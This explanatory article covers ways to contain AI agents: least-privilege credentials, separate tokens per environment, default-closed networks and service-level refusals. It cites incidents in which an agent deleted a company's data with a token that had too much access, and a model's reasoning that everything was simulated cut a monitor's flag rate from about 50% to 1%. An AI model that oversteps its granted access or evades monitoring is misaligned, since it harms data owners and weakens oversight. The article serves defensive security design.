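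A second model that monitors the first is only partly independent of it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Such reasoning has no effect on a service that refuses a credential.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. At the airline, the agent's own access could be limited to reading the current customer's booking. The component that runs the gate would hold the only credential that the booking system accepts for the agent's cancellations. The booking system would then reject any cancellation the model attempted without going through the gate.

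Separate credentials apply the same idea to each task and environment. PocketOS would have had one token for domains and another for storage, with different ones for staging and production. Where credentials are stored also matters, because the airline's whole arrangement in the opening example fails if the agent can read the file containing the staff password. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to keep the keys for its models outside the environment where the agent works.

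A default-closed network blocks every outgoing connection that nobody has explicitly allowed. Anthropic's new rules for security tests allow a connection only to the model itself, and the partner must verify this before every test. The verification is essential because everyone involved in the four incidents believed the network was closed. The rules also require prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the old wording is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as fake. The new wording is still a valid instruction in that case, but unlike a closed network, it works only if the model follows it.

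Refusals by these systems are useful evidence about the agent. If Railway had refused the deletion and told PocketOS, Crane would have been warned early about the agent without losing any data. A company that blocks such requests without recording them protects its data but learns nothing about the model.

The main drawback of narrow access is that the agent can't handle the unexpected, and doing so is often the reason for using an agent. If the live service fails overnight, an agent limited to staging can't repair it, so someone has to wake up and do it. On a closed network, a coding agent can't read new documentation or install a library until a person approves the source. Security tests may also be less realistic without the internet. Anthropic accepts that some of them need it, and says it will work with partners to find out whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out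 of bounds.

Someone also has to work out what access each task needs. People in a hurry tend to choose the broadest option, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's "path of least resistance" led to a token with too much access. Anthropic began a wider security effort in April, before it discovered the incidents. The changes included cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Neither Railway nor Anthropic reports how much useful work the tighter limits prevent.

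Narrow access also can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it still has. An agent that may cancel the current customer's bookings can still cancel the wrong one, so the airline also needs its gate and the customer's approval. But the airline's agent has only four tools and a predictable job, so it would lose very little by giving up any other access. A coding agent is valuable partly because it can use things that nobody thought to list, so its owners will be more tempted to leave a powerful token where it can find it.
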